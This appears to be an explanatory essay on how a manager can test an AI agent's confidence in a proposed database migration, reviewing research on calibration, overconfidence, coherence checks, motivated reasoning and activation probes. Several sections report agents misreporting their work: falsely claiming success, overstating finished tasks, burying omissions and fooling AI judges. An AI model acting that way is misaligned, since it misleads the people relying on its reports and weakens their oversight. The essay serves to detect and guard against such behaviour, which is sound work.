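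These cases come from 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, so they can't show that the agent is underconfident overall. One forecast in the same article went wrong in the opposite direction. The agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value by the end of the year, but it lost about 5%. The agent had written seven paragraphs on why the peso would fall and only one bullet point on the election result that supported the peso.

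The correction therefore has to come from the agent's own record on the same kind of claim. It may be small for agents that already forecast fairly well. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that correcting a forecasting system's probabilities after the system produced them raised its score by between 0.7 and 1.8 points on an index derived from the Brier score. The gains were larger on questions where the system had no crowd forecast to use.

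### Confidence that rises during an argument

A stated probability also depends on when the judge asks for it. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates on policy questions between pairs drawn from ten language models. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech both models privately bet between 0 and 100 on their chance of winning.

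When two models debate, one wins and the other loses, so their chances of winning must add up to 100% and average 50%, however uneven the pairing. The debaters' opening bets on their own chances averaged 72.9%. That average rose to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches, though hearing the other side should have raised some debaters' confidence and lowered others', leaving the average unchanged. By the end, both models put their own chances at 75% or more in 61.7% of the debates.

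The researchers then had models debate copies of themselves and told them that their opponents were equally capable. The average bet still rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the researchers told models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average bet rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Prompting models to consider why the opponent might win reduced the increase to about three points, but their average bet still started at 67%.

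Each model placed its bet after writing its own latest speech but before seeing the opponent's, so it always had one more argument on its own side than on the other. This weakness in the design doesn't fully explain the result, because a careful debater would allow for the missing speech. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and they bet on who would win, not on whether a claim was true. The AI judges often disagreed about who had won, but the argument from the 50% average doesn't depend on knowing the winner.

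For the head of operations, the practical danger is that the agent's stated confidence may rise under questioning. Suppose the agent puts the migration at 95% on Monday, hears three objections, answers them, and puts it at 98% on Thursday. At 98% the plan would be worth $272,000, more than three times its value at 95%. But if the agent's confidence tends to rise whenever it defends a position, the three extra points come from the arguing. A judge can protect against this by recording the first figure before any discussion and keeping it separate from later ones, which may need a larger correction.

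### What listeners do with stated confidence

This matters because confident wording influences people. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's" or a phrase expressing certainty. Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. When the opening was strongly worded, they relied on the answer 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

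Whether that is too often depends on the model. In a separate test, averaged over five languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 49% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Participants who see only a confident phrase can't tell how reliable the model behind it is. Hedging doesn't reliably solve the problem. Models hedged more in Japanese, but people also took less notice of hedges in Japanese than in English.

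An AI system's stated confidence is useful when it tracks accuracy. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, then revise their answers after seeing advice from a simulated AI system labelled with high, medium or low confidence. Each participant saw a mix of fitting and misleading labels, with no way to tell them apart, and people followed the labels. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the label fitted (high confidence in right advice or low confidence in wrong advice), but by only 2 where it was the wrong way round.

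However, 2022 work by the Stanford researchers Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, cited by Fregosi and colleagues, suggests that exaggerating an AI system's confidence can sometimes improve the decisions people make with it. If people give good advice too little weight, an adviser that says 95% when it means 85% may lead them to give it about the right weight. This approach depends on knowing how much the listener discounts the advice, and it fails with one who takes the number literally, such as the head of operations who multiplies the agent's 95% by $6.4 million. Exaggeration would also spoil the track record, since nobody could later tell how much of the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was error and how much was deliberate exaggeration.

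Van Zant's *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* reviews earlier experiments, including two papers by Tenney and colleagues from 2007 and 2008. It reports that clients tend to prefer whoever sounds surest, but that those with clear feedback about accuracy reward accurate advisers and penalise overconfident ones. The experiments with feedback on quiz advice suggest the same.

Penalties may not reduce an adviser's overconfidence, though. Van Zant had 216 people predict over ten rounds whether a stock would end above or below a given price. Some were advisers, who earned raffle tickets when a client chose to see their predictions. The client was an algorithm modelled on real people's choices, and after a wrong prediction each extra point of stated confidence cut the adviser's odds of being hired again by 5%. Other participants made the same predictions privately. Average confidence was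 81% and accuracy 53%. The advisers were somewhat more overconfident than the private group and remained so in the last round, even though it lost them business. Only the private participants became less overconfident after a mistake.

Van Zant's later experiments suggest that the advisers were deliberately trying to look competent, but we shouldn't assume that a language model has the same motive. The result is still a reason not to rely on the agent to correct its own overconfidence. An AI agent may not retain last month's reprimand unless someone includes it in the prompt or the developer retrains the agent. The company will get more from correcting the agent's stated confidence than from reprimanding the agent.

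### When the record does not fit the plan

The 40 claims are useful only if the claim about the migration is like them. Agents make most of their checkable claims about routine work, where results arrive within minutes. A company replaces its customer database perhaps once a decade, and each new data point would mean risking another $6 million.

A track record can also mislead when routine claims outnumber the relevant ones. Suppose the agent had made another 200 claims at 95% about trivial matters, such as whether a file would open, and all of them came true. Its record would be 234 out of 240, or 97.5%, and it would look slightly underconfident, though its judgment of harder work would not have changed. Xu and colleagues found that models tend to be too cautious on easy tasks and too sure on hard ones, so a record built on easy tasks is likely to hide overconfidence on hard ones. For much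 the same reason, people who had learned from experience that a quiz adviser was reliable followed it when it gave a wrong answer.

A change of instructions can also make the track record less reliable. When Xu and colleagues told models to answer as an expert, the models stated higher confidence than when told to answer as a layman, but their accuracy was about the same. If the company rewrites the agent's prompt to make it act as a senior database engineer, or the developer replaces the underlying model, a stated confidence of 95% may not correspond to the same accuracy as it did last year.

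The agent may also be well calibrated about everything except its own proposals. Suppose 20 of the 40 claims were predictions about other people's work, of which 19 came true, and 20 were about the agent's own plans, of which 15 came true. The total is still 34, but a calibrated agent would get 15 or fewer out of 20 right only about 0.3% of the time. The relevant figure for the migration is then 75%, at which the plan loses $1.2 million on average. Applying the overall figure of 85% would overstate the reliability of the agent's plans and understate that of its other predictions.

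Evidence that models favour their own work in this way is mixed. In a small test with 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, while Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own. GPT solved more of the tasks in the full set, so its solutions may have deserved some of the higher ratings from both models. The debates suggest that having to argue a case may be enough to produce the same bias, since those models overrated their chances while defending positions that the researchers had assigned to them.

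The company should keep a separate record of the agent's own proposals, listing for each one the probability the agent first stated, the stakes, and the outcome as someone else judged it. It should also decide how to divide the claims into groups before looking at the results, because a judge who splits 40 claims by weekday, system and message length will sooner or later find a group that looks terrible by chance.

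That record won't exist by Friday if nobody has kept it. The judge can still use the agent's record on routine fixes, but mainly as a reason for doubt. If the agent has been overconfident about small fixes, the judge has no reason to believe its 95% on the largest job of the year, but a good record on small fixes doesn't show that its confidence is accurate on a job that size.

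## What the written argument shows

The head of operations has the agent's memo but no record of its earlier proposals to consult by Friday. How much the judge can learn from a feature of the memo depends largely on how hard it is for an agent with a poor case to include it. Any agent can write that it has weighed the risks carefully, but one whose rehearsals failed would find it harder to write that they succeeded and attach the logs because, like Milgrom's salesman, it can hide a result more easily than falsify one.

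Training can make features that are easy to produce uninformative. If raters prefer memos that discuss risks, models will learn to add a paragraph on risks to every memo, whether the plan is good or bad.

| Feature of the memo | Cost to a poor case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | Low | Tested: it misled AI judges |
| Length | Low | Tested: it made readers surer but no better at spotting errors |
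| Fluency | Low | Argued for |
| Hedges | Low | Tested: readers respond to them, deserved or not |
| A paragraph on risks | Low | Argued for, from one user's experience |
| Premises with records attached | High, if someone checks | Tested: checking exposed most false claims |
| A probability for each step | Moderate | Partly tested, with mixed results |
| An observation that would change the recommendation | High, if specific | Argued for |
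| Predictions recorded in advance | High, if specific | Argued for |

### Features that cost little

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports an experiment that varied the length of AI explanations and the uncertainty they expressed. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answer but no better at telling likely right answers from likely wrong ones.

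In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with prepared answers from a fictitious AI system. People relied more on an answer that came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. This may be because readers judge an explanation by how fluent or expert it sounds instead of working through it, but the experiment did not vary fluency separately.

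Hedges lower readers' confidence, which helps if the agent hedges where it is likely to be wrong. But a hedge is easy to add, and a vague one can protect the agent from being caught in a mistake. If the agent writes that the migration "should go smoothly", even a failure on Monday won't show that it was wrong.

AI judges can also mistake confidence for success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which software checked whether the agent had changed the booking or issued the refund. When agents failed, they often claimed success. Five models judged whether each task was complete, and none did much better than chance at telling false claims of success from true ones (the best AUROC was 0.64). When the models compared two failed conversations, they usually rated the one where the agent claimed success as more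 complete than the one where it admitted failure.

The wording did contain some information. A simple program that learned word patterns from conversations with known outcomes reached an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks. But its AUROC fell to about 0.69 when it moved between airline and retail conversations, so a company would need labelled examples from its own work. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed both the program's and the AI judges' verdicts about 20–25% of the time.

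A paragraph on risks can be just as uninformative. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, describes agents that skip part of a task and then write a report that has a limitations section but doesn't make the omission clear. This is testimony from his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, mostly on hard tasks, not a measurement. The migration agent could do something similar by writing that "some older integrations may need follow-up" when it knows that the billing program will stop working.

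### Claims that can catch the agent out

Kim and colleagues also added clickable sources to some answers. The sources made people rely more on right answers, though the effect was weaker than that of explanations. They also made people rely less on wrong answers, which explanations did not. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so, and those questions may have differed in other ways.

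In Advani's customer-service data, false claims of success were rare where someone else could check. They made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, but 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could verify the result. There was only one telecom setting, and it differed in other ways too, so Advani treats the link to checking as a hypothesis.

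In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents' reports to GPT-6 Astra, along with records of what the agents had done. The model caught 60% of the unfaithful claims when simply asked to find them, and 87% when told to compare each claim with the records, guided by a list of common faults. With the second method, 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers used their own annotations as the standard.

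An attached record supports a claim only if it concerns the same thing as the claim. In one case, an agent reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check, but the check had tested an older version of the program. The head of operations should therefore ask whether the rehearsal logs come from the current version of the migration and from a full copy of the data.

The agent can also make its recommendation easier to test by naming an observation that would change it, such as "Postpone if Thursday's trial copy takes more than six hours." "I would reconsider if serious problems emerged" doesn't count, because the agent can decide later what is serious. If a workable migration would meet the six-hour limit 90% of the time and an unworkable one 30% of the time, meeting it raises the chance of success from the base rate of 70% to 87.5%, and missing it lowers the chance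 to 25%.

The agent should record the prediction before the trial. Otherwise, it can explain afterwards that eight hours was within the normal range. The limit also has to be one that most bad plans would fail to meet.

### Six steps at 97%

The judge can test some claims using only the memo. It divides the weekend's work into six steps: stop changes to the old database, copy the records, compare the copy with the original, redirect the company's programs, restart billing, and reopen to customers. The plan works only if all six steps succeed, and the agent gives each step a 97% chance of success and the whole plan 95%.

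If the steps are independent, the chance that all six succeed is

0.97^6 ≈ 83.3%.

At that figure, the company would lose $669,000 on average.

Steps in the same plan are seldom independent, but we can still set limits on the plan's chance of success. The plan can't be more likely to succeed than any one of its steps, so its chance is at most 97%. The chance that something fails can't exceed the sum of the six failure chances, which is 18%, so the plan's chance is at least 82%. The agent's 95% is within this range, so it is possible.

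The agent's figures can all be right only if step failures nearly always coincide. They imply that 5% of such migrations fail, but the failure chances of the individual steps add up to 18%, so the average failed migration must contain 18/5 = 3.6 failed steps. Failures coincide least if 2.4% of migrations fail at a single step and 2.6% fail at all six. Even then, 87% of step failures occur alongside another failure. If the steps were independent, 14% would.

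The agent may be able to defend this. Perhaps all six steps depend on one network connection, and hardly anything else can go wrong. An engineer can then check how reliable the connection is and whether the steps have so few other risks. Or the agent may reply that it can repeat a failed step before Monday, so the plan doesn't need every step to work the first time. The head of operations can then ask how much spare time the schedule has.

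That defence fails if the 97% means the chance that each step works *given that the earlier ones did*. The chance for the whole plan is then 0.97⁶, or 83.3%, whether or not the steps are independent. The agent's 95% contradicts this, and a bettor who could trade at the agent's odds would be certain to profit. The bettor sells the agent, for 95 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the whole plan works. They bet 83.3 cents of this on the first step and stake the winnings on each later step in turn. They keep the remaining 11.7 cents whatever happens, because the bets return the $1 they owe if all six steps work, and they owe nothing if any step fails.

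A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent, meaning they don't contradict each other, exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used this theorem to test 15 models' forecasts of stock returns, asking each question in a separate session. The profit a bettor could guarantee ranged from about 0.2% of the amount staked for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. Forecasts were less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days, so a model's plans with many connected steps may also be less coherent.

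The models with more coherent forecasts tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) likewise reports a strong correlation between consistency and accuracy. But these results compare forecasters across many questions, and coherence reveals much less about a single memo. A forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome is perfectly coherent. An agent that knows about the check can also pass it by raising its stated probability for each step to 99.15%, so that the steps multiply to 95%, without learning anything new about the migration.

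The product also depends on how many steps the agent divides the plan into. At 97% a step, three steps give 91.3% and twelve give 69.4%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* found a related problem with combining an agent's confidence in each step to predict which tasks would fail. On simulated household tasks, the combined score predicted failure well, but replacing the agent's confidence with random numbers worked about as well, because the score mostly reflected how many steps the agent had taken. On online shopping tasks, the agent's real figures did somewhat better than random ones. The head of operations should ask what evidence supports each 97%, and use the multiplication to find contradictions, not to estimate the plan's chance of success.

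### Excited and measured memos

A judge who has read about manic advocacy may give too much weight to a memo's excitement. Suppose agents write excitedly about 60% of the plans that would fail and 50% of those that would work. Excitement is then only weak evidence against a plan. If checked records support a 97% chance of success, an excited memo should lower that chance only to 96.4%, and the plan would still be worth about $171,000. An agent may also sound excited because the last rehearsal went well.

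The 60% and 50% are invented, and excitement that grew without new evidence would count for more.

The opposite mistake is to trust a memo because it sounds measured. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes reasoned calmly even when researchers had steered it towards desperation and cheating, and ordinary errors can also be stated calmly. In one case that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent had to repair a database with missing tables. It added code and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other programs used them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code discarded every instruction that would have created a table.

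Plausible detail can reassure an AI reviewer in the same way. In one software task, Kaddour and colleagues asked an agent to estimate the chance of success before it saw a solution. It estimated 45%, on the grounds that the exact name of a browser setting would be hard to know without a reference. A reviewing agent built on the same model then read the finished code, judged that the logic "seems sound" and estimated 82%, but the code failed. All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before they saw a solution than after, though the differences were too small to rule out chance. A head of operations could reasonably write down their own estimate of the risk before opening the memo.

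Asking for the agent's chain of thought can make the judge's assessment worse. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that reading a model's reasoning can lead a weak judge to accept an answer it would have rejected without the reasoning, while a stronger judge was rarely misled.

### Overselling finished work

A memo about a plan also reports past work, such as rehearsals and reviews, and agents often overstate what that work achieved. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They separately analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user's challenge, and 69% of these overstated what the work had achieved. In one database migration, the task was to give every table the same indexes, which speed up searches. The agent's tests passed and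 it reported "All tasks complete", but for tables with a certain kind of key, its code stopped before adding the indexes.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* found that agents often left files unread and misled the user about it. The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 77%, partly because many of these admissions came from a job where the defects were hard to spot. A candid report can therefore describe worse work than a false one, but its reader knows not to rely on the review.

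In that study, the agents' own records contradicted their reports, so the researchers could count a claim as false without deciding whether the agent meant to mislead. For other claims, it is harder to tell whether the agent misrepresented its work or couldn't assess it accurately. A reader commenting on Greenblatt's essay at Redwood Research asked how he distinguished the two.

Some of Greenblatt's observations suggest misreporting. When he asked agents whether they had completed all their instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't, so the information was probably available to them when they wrote the report. But he also saw agents give nonsensical excuses for stopping early, and found it hard to tell whether the agents believed these excuses. An admission may also be sycophancy. The head of operations can test for this by asking about a step that the logs show the agent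 completed.

Other evidence points to poor self-assessment. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that ran business software and almost always reported success, even when its solution was wrong. Faulty code produced an error message, but a bad business decision usually didn't, so the agent could easily mistake code that ran for a correct solution. In one case it invented a rule requiring damaged LED boards to be kept in the fridge, and wrote working code to apply it.

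The head of operations needs different checks for the two faults. Comparing the memo with the logs will show whether the agent misreported a rehearsal. If the agent misjudged the rehearsal, the memo will match the logs, with both showing that the copy finished without errors, and the fault will appear only when someone runs a test the agent didn't think of, such as having the billing program produce an invoice from the new database.

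## Testing whether the conclusion drove the reasoning

An agent that chose this weekend before looking for reasons could still write a memo that passes all these checks. The rehearsals it mentions may have taken place, its logs may match its report, and its probabilities may be consistent with each other. To find out whether the conclusion came first, the judge has to see what the agent would write if it started from a different conclusion.

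### Reasons that would satisfy a neutral reader

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed decades of psychological research and distinguished two kinds of goals. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the reasoning they think most suitable. People with a directional goal want a particular answer and use the reasoning they think most likely to produce it.

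Kunda proposes that people with a directional goal try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough evidence for it. The goal affects which memories and rules they look for. Someone who wants to believe they will do well at university may recall more past successes than failures, then devise a theory about why their personality suits academic work. They feel objective because they don't notice that they have used only part of what they know, or that they might have been able to justify the opposite.

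If Kunda is right, a careful reading of one memo can't reveal motivated reasoning, because the reasoner built the argument to satisfy a careful reader. An agent with no directional goal might have written the same text, as with the four companies' identical memos. It differs from a motivated agent in what it would have written if the rehearsals had failed or there had been no deadline.

Testers can easily question a language model again without showing it its earlier conclusion, because a new instance has no access to an earlier conversation unless someone includes it in the prompt. They can't do the same with a person, who can't be made to forget the conclusion.

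### Asking with and without a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used this property to test for motivated reasoning. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint in favour of one option. They repeated this for every option, so most of the hints were wrong. Suppose the hint favours option B:

| Class | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
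|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A | B |
| Resistant | A | A |
| Aligned | B | B |

Anyone can recognise a resistant answer, because it goes against the hint. But a motivated answer and an aligned one both argue for B, and only the answer without the hint tells them apart. (Occasionally a model switched to an option that the hint didn't favour.)

The researchers tested three small models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, on up to 4,000 questions from each of four datasets: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science), AQuA (algebra) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). They hinted at an option by saying that an expert had chosen it, marking it as correct in a formatting tag, or inserting an earlier reply in which the model appeared to have chosen it.

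The fake earlier reply produced the most motivated answers and the tag produced the fewest. The models resisted most often in algebra, where a wrong answer conflicts with the working, and gave many more motivated answers on everyday knowledge, which leaves more room for interpretation. Whether to migrate this weekend is probably more like an everyday question, and the agent's Monday message recommending the move is much like the fake earlier reply.

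A different experiment isolates the effect of a model's own earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and asked for a final answer. The model switched 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when "xx" replaced that answer. When the advice was blank and the first answer was visible, the model never switched.

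The first answer contained no new evidence about the city, since the same model had produced it from the same question. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to stick with a visible answer. The models gave opposing advice more weight than its stated accuracy justified, so the migration agent may be overreacting if it withdraws its recommendation after a single objection.

### Reading the model's activations

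Mirtaheri and Belkin also looked for signs of motivated reasoning inside the models. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's activations without changing them. The training labels came from the paired test, so a probe like this can't replace the test entirely, because someone has to run the test on many questions first.

For comparison, they gave GPT-5-nano the question, the hint, the full chain of thought and the answer, and asked whether the hint had changed the answer. For the expert and tag hints, they left out responses whose chain of thought mentioned the hint. Probes that read the activations at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a narrower one for Llama. In one case, Qwen switched from A to B after a tag favoured B, and defended B in its chain of thought without mentioning the tag. GPT-5-nano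 judged that the tag had not changed the answer, but the probe correctly detected that it had.

Probes applied to the model's activations before it wrote any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the full reasoning. On the harder task of distinguishing motivated answers in advance from both aligned and resistant ones, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance.

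A rough calculation shows how much a judge can infer from a probe with such a score. Suppose the probe's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for motivated cases and one for the rest, and the probe flags every case that scores above the midpoint between them. At an AUROC of 0.82, it flags 74% of motivated cases and 26% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 2.9. At 0.65, it flags 61% and 39%, a ratio of 1.5. If half of an agent's answers were motivated, a flag would raise the chance that a particular answer is motivated from 50% to 74% with the better probe and to 61% with the worse one. That would be a good reason to investigate the answer, but not enough to conclude that it was motivated.

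The researchers also trained probes to recover which option the hint had favoured. At the end of the reasoning, these probes were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, compared with 20% to 25% by guessing. For example, when Qwen answered MMLU questions after an expert hint, probe accuracy at one layer was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to the 25% chance level in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its final answer.

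The probes could recover the hint even when the model had rejected it. Recovering the hint therefore shows that the model still represents it, but doesn't show that the hint decided the answer, or that the model reasoned freely for a while and then went back to an answer it had already chosen.

The probes have worked only on small models, multiple-choice questions and planted hints. Mirtaheri and Belkin don't know which features of the activations the probes rely on, and say the probes still need testing on other tasks and subtler influences. A company that uses a commercial model usually can't read the model's activations, but it can run the paired test.

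### Rerunning the migration question

The head of operations first needs a file of facts that doesn't contain the agent's conclusion. An engineer should compile it from the company's records, because a file the agent compiled could leave out the same things as the memo. It should contain the schedule, the payoffs, a list of the programs that use the old database, and the logs of every rehearsal, including the failures. It should omit the agent's recommendation, its 95% figure and the instruction to finish this quarter.

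Twenty new instances of the model then read the file and recommend either moving this weekend or waiting. Another twenty do the same after also reading the agent's messages since Monday. Suppose 19 of the 20 instances that read the messages recommend moving, but only 8 of the 20 that read the file alone do. If the messages made no difference, a gap at least this large in this direction would occur by chance only about twice in 10,000 tests.

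A judge can't class a single run as motivated or aligned here, because the model may answer differently each time. But if the two rates are accurate, at least 55% of runs (95% − 40%) would recommend the move with the history and waiting without it. The share can't exceed 60%, because only 60% of runs recommend waiting without the history. So 58% to 63% of the model's recommendations for the move with the history depend on it. These figures are rough because there were only 20 runs. The 40% rate comes from 8 out of 20, which a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 64% could plausibly produce.

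The 8 out of 20 is the share of runs that recommended moving, not the migration's chance of success. When estimates of that chance are near the break-even probability of 93.75%, a small change in them can change many recommendations. Twenty runs that each estimated 92% would all recommend waiting, and twenty that each estimated 95% would all recommend moving. If the estimates vary between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, an average of 95.4% with the history and 93.5% without it would be enough to produce the 19 and the 8. The judge should therefore ask every run for a probability as well as a recommendation.

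Next, the judge can have an engineer edit the messages so that the agent appears to have recommended waiting, with equal confidence, and give them to another twenty instances. If only two of these recommend the move, the model seems to follow whatever it appears to have said before. If eight do, the same number as with the facts alone, the commitment to waiting had no visible effect, and something else in the original messages may have led the model to recommend the move.

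Presenting the plan as someone else's work may also help. According to *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rate their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models.

Each run should also include the strongest case against its own recommendation. The judge should ignore how persuasive these cases are and look for facts that the memo left out. If several cases mention that the billing program reads from the old database every night, an engineer can check that before Friday. Opponents and separate reviewers can look for more omissions.

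The judge can also keep the agent's history and change the evidence. Suppose an engineer replaces the rehearsal logs with a set in which half the rehearsals failed and adjusts the messages to match, but 18 of 20 runs still recommend the move. The model then recommends the move in 95% of runs on good evidence and 90% of runs on bad evidence. The likelihood ratio is only 1.06, so the recommendation is almost worthless as evidence.

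### Instability and shared error

Repeating a question shows how much the answers vary, but it can't show whether they are right on average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these two parts of a model's error:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Suppose the migration's true chance of success is 90%, and two agents each estimate it many times. The errors below are in squared percentage points.

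| Agent | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Error of one estimate | Error of an average of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 95% | 3 points | 25 + 9 = 34 | 25 + 0.45 ≈ 25.5 |
| Erratic | 90% | 6 points | 0 + 36 = 36 | 0 + 1.8 = 1.8 |

A single estimate from either agent is about equally inaccurate. After 20 estimates, the erratic agent's average is very close to the truth, but the steady agent's is still about five points too high. The judge doesn't know the true chance and sees only the averages and the scatter, so the judge could easily trust the steady agent more.

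Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect of averaging in a real model, o4-mini. They collected 320 answers to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same.

They also measured the two parts of the error in several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, usually with at least 30 answers per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate but less consistent. If one of the twenty migration runs reasons for far longer than the others, the judge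 has no grounds to give it extra weight.

For hard tasks, repetition is worth the effort because a single answer may depend largely on luck. The judge can easily repeat a recommendation, though not the migration itself. But repetition won't expose an error that every run shares. If the engineer's file doesn't mention the billing program, all twenty runs may overlook it. The runs also come from the same model, so they share whatever overconfidence it acquired in training.

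Repeating the question is also not enough to expose motivated reasoning. If the judge had rerun it only with the agent's history, 19 of 20 runs would have agreed, and the recommendation would have looked very stable. The runs with only the facts agreed much less. In this example, the history pulled the model's answers in the same direction, and the judge found this out only by changing the context.

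The runs must also be able to differ. Developers can set a model to choose the most probable next word every time, as Mirtaheri and Belkin did. It will then give much the same answer whenever the prompt is the same, so twenty identical recommendations from it are no better evidence than one. The judge should turn this setting off if possible, and vary the wording of the question and the order of the documents. Hägele and colleagues varied the worked examples in their prompts for a similar reason.

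Measuring bias requires a known right answer, which is why Hägele and colleagues used questions with answer keys and programs with tests. The head of operations has no answer key for this weekend, so the closest substitute is to run the model on past migrations whose outcomes the company knows, leaving those outcomes out of the file.

### When the history contains real information

The agent may have changed its answer for a good reason. Its messages might include the news that the database vendor is sending a specialist for the weekend, which isn't in the engineer's file. More optimism would then be justified in the runs that included the messages, and the gap between 19 and 8 would reflect better information.

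Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades. Kunda reports that critics in the 1970s reinterpreted the evidence for motivated reasoning. They argued that people drew flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem plausible. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, make a similar criticism of two common types of experiment. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary whether its result suits the reader's politics. In the other, they vary which party endorses the same information. Tappin and colleagues argue that both changes affect other influences on reasoning as well as motivation. For example, someone who thinks their party supports better policies has a reason to take its endorsement seriously.

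*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* gives a general version of the objection. For any person with a directional motive, one can describe a perfectly rational reasoner with different starting beliefs who would reach the same beliefs, whatever the evidence. Comparing how people with different starting beliefs react to evidence therefore can't show which of them are motivated. Nor does a rational explanation of someone's reaction show that they had no motive.

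The objection also applies to some of Mirtaheri and Belkin's hints. A sensible student who is unsure should pay attention to an expert's choice, so some "motivated" answers may be reasonable deference, even if the chain of thought ought to have mentioned it. An earlier reply by the same model, given without reasons, provides much less reason to defer, yet it changed the most answers. But in that version the user also asked the model to explain its reasoning, which may have encouraged the model to defend the reply.

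The judge can answer much of this objection by removing only the commitment. In the original comparison, the runs with the facts alone included none of the agent's messages, so they also lacked the news about the specialist. An engineer should prepare another version of the messages that omits only the recommendation, the 95% and the deadline, and keeps every observation. If about eight of 20 runs still recommend the move, missing information doesn't explain the gap, because these runs included the same observations as the runs with the full history. If 17 do, the observations probably explain most of the gap. The engineer can then check whether the specialist is really coming and, if so, add this to the file.

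Starting beliefs are less of a problem with models than with people, who bring different experience to the same evidence. Instances of one model differ only in their input and in the random sampling of their output.

The answer is only partial because the recommendation may itself be evidence. The earlier instance may have run commands or read files without recording the results, then based its conclusion on them. In that case, deleting the recommendation would remove information along with the commitment. Deleting it also makes the messages shorter and less forceful, which may affect the model's response.

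In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) gave everyone the same arguments about real American ballot proposals and randomly assigned people to argue for or against. Some learned their side before they saw the arguments and others afterwards. The order shouldn't matter to a rational reader. People who learned their side afterwards were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal if they had to argue for it than if they had to argue against it, but the difference was nearly 12% among people who knew their side from the start.

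In a companion experiment, people only evaluated the proposals, and the researchers told them about party endorsements either before or after the arguments. The order made no detectable difference. Having to argue for a side may therefore distort people's reasoning more than belonging to one, which is a reason for concern about an agent assigned to argue for a plan.

The head of operations can run the same test by having twenty instances read the instruction to finish this quarter before the rehearsal logs and twenty read it after them. Both groups get the same information, so missing facts can't explain a difference between them. The order itself still could, since people tend to remember what they read at the beginning and end of a list, and a model may also respond to where a document appears. Moving an irrelevant document of about the same length would show how large that effect is.

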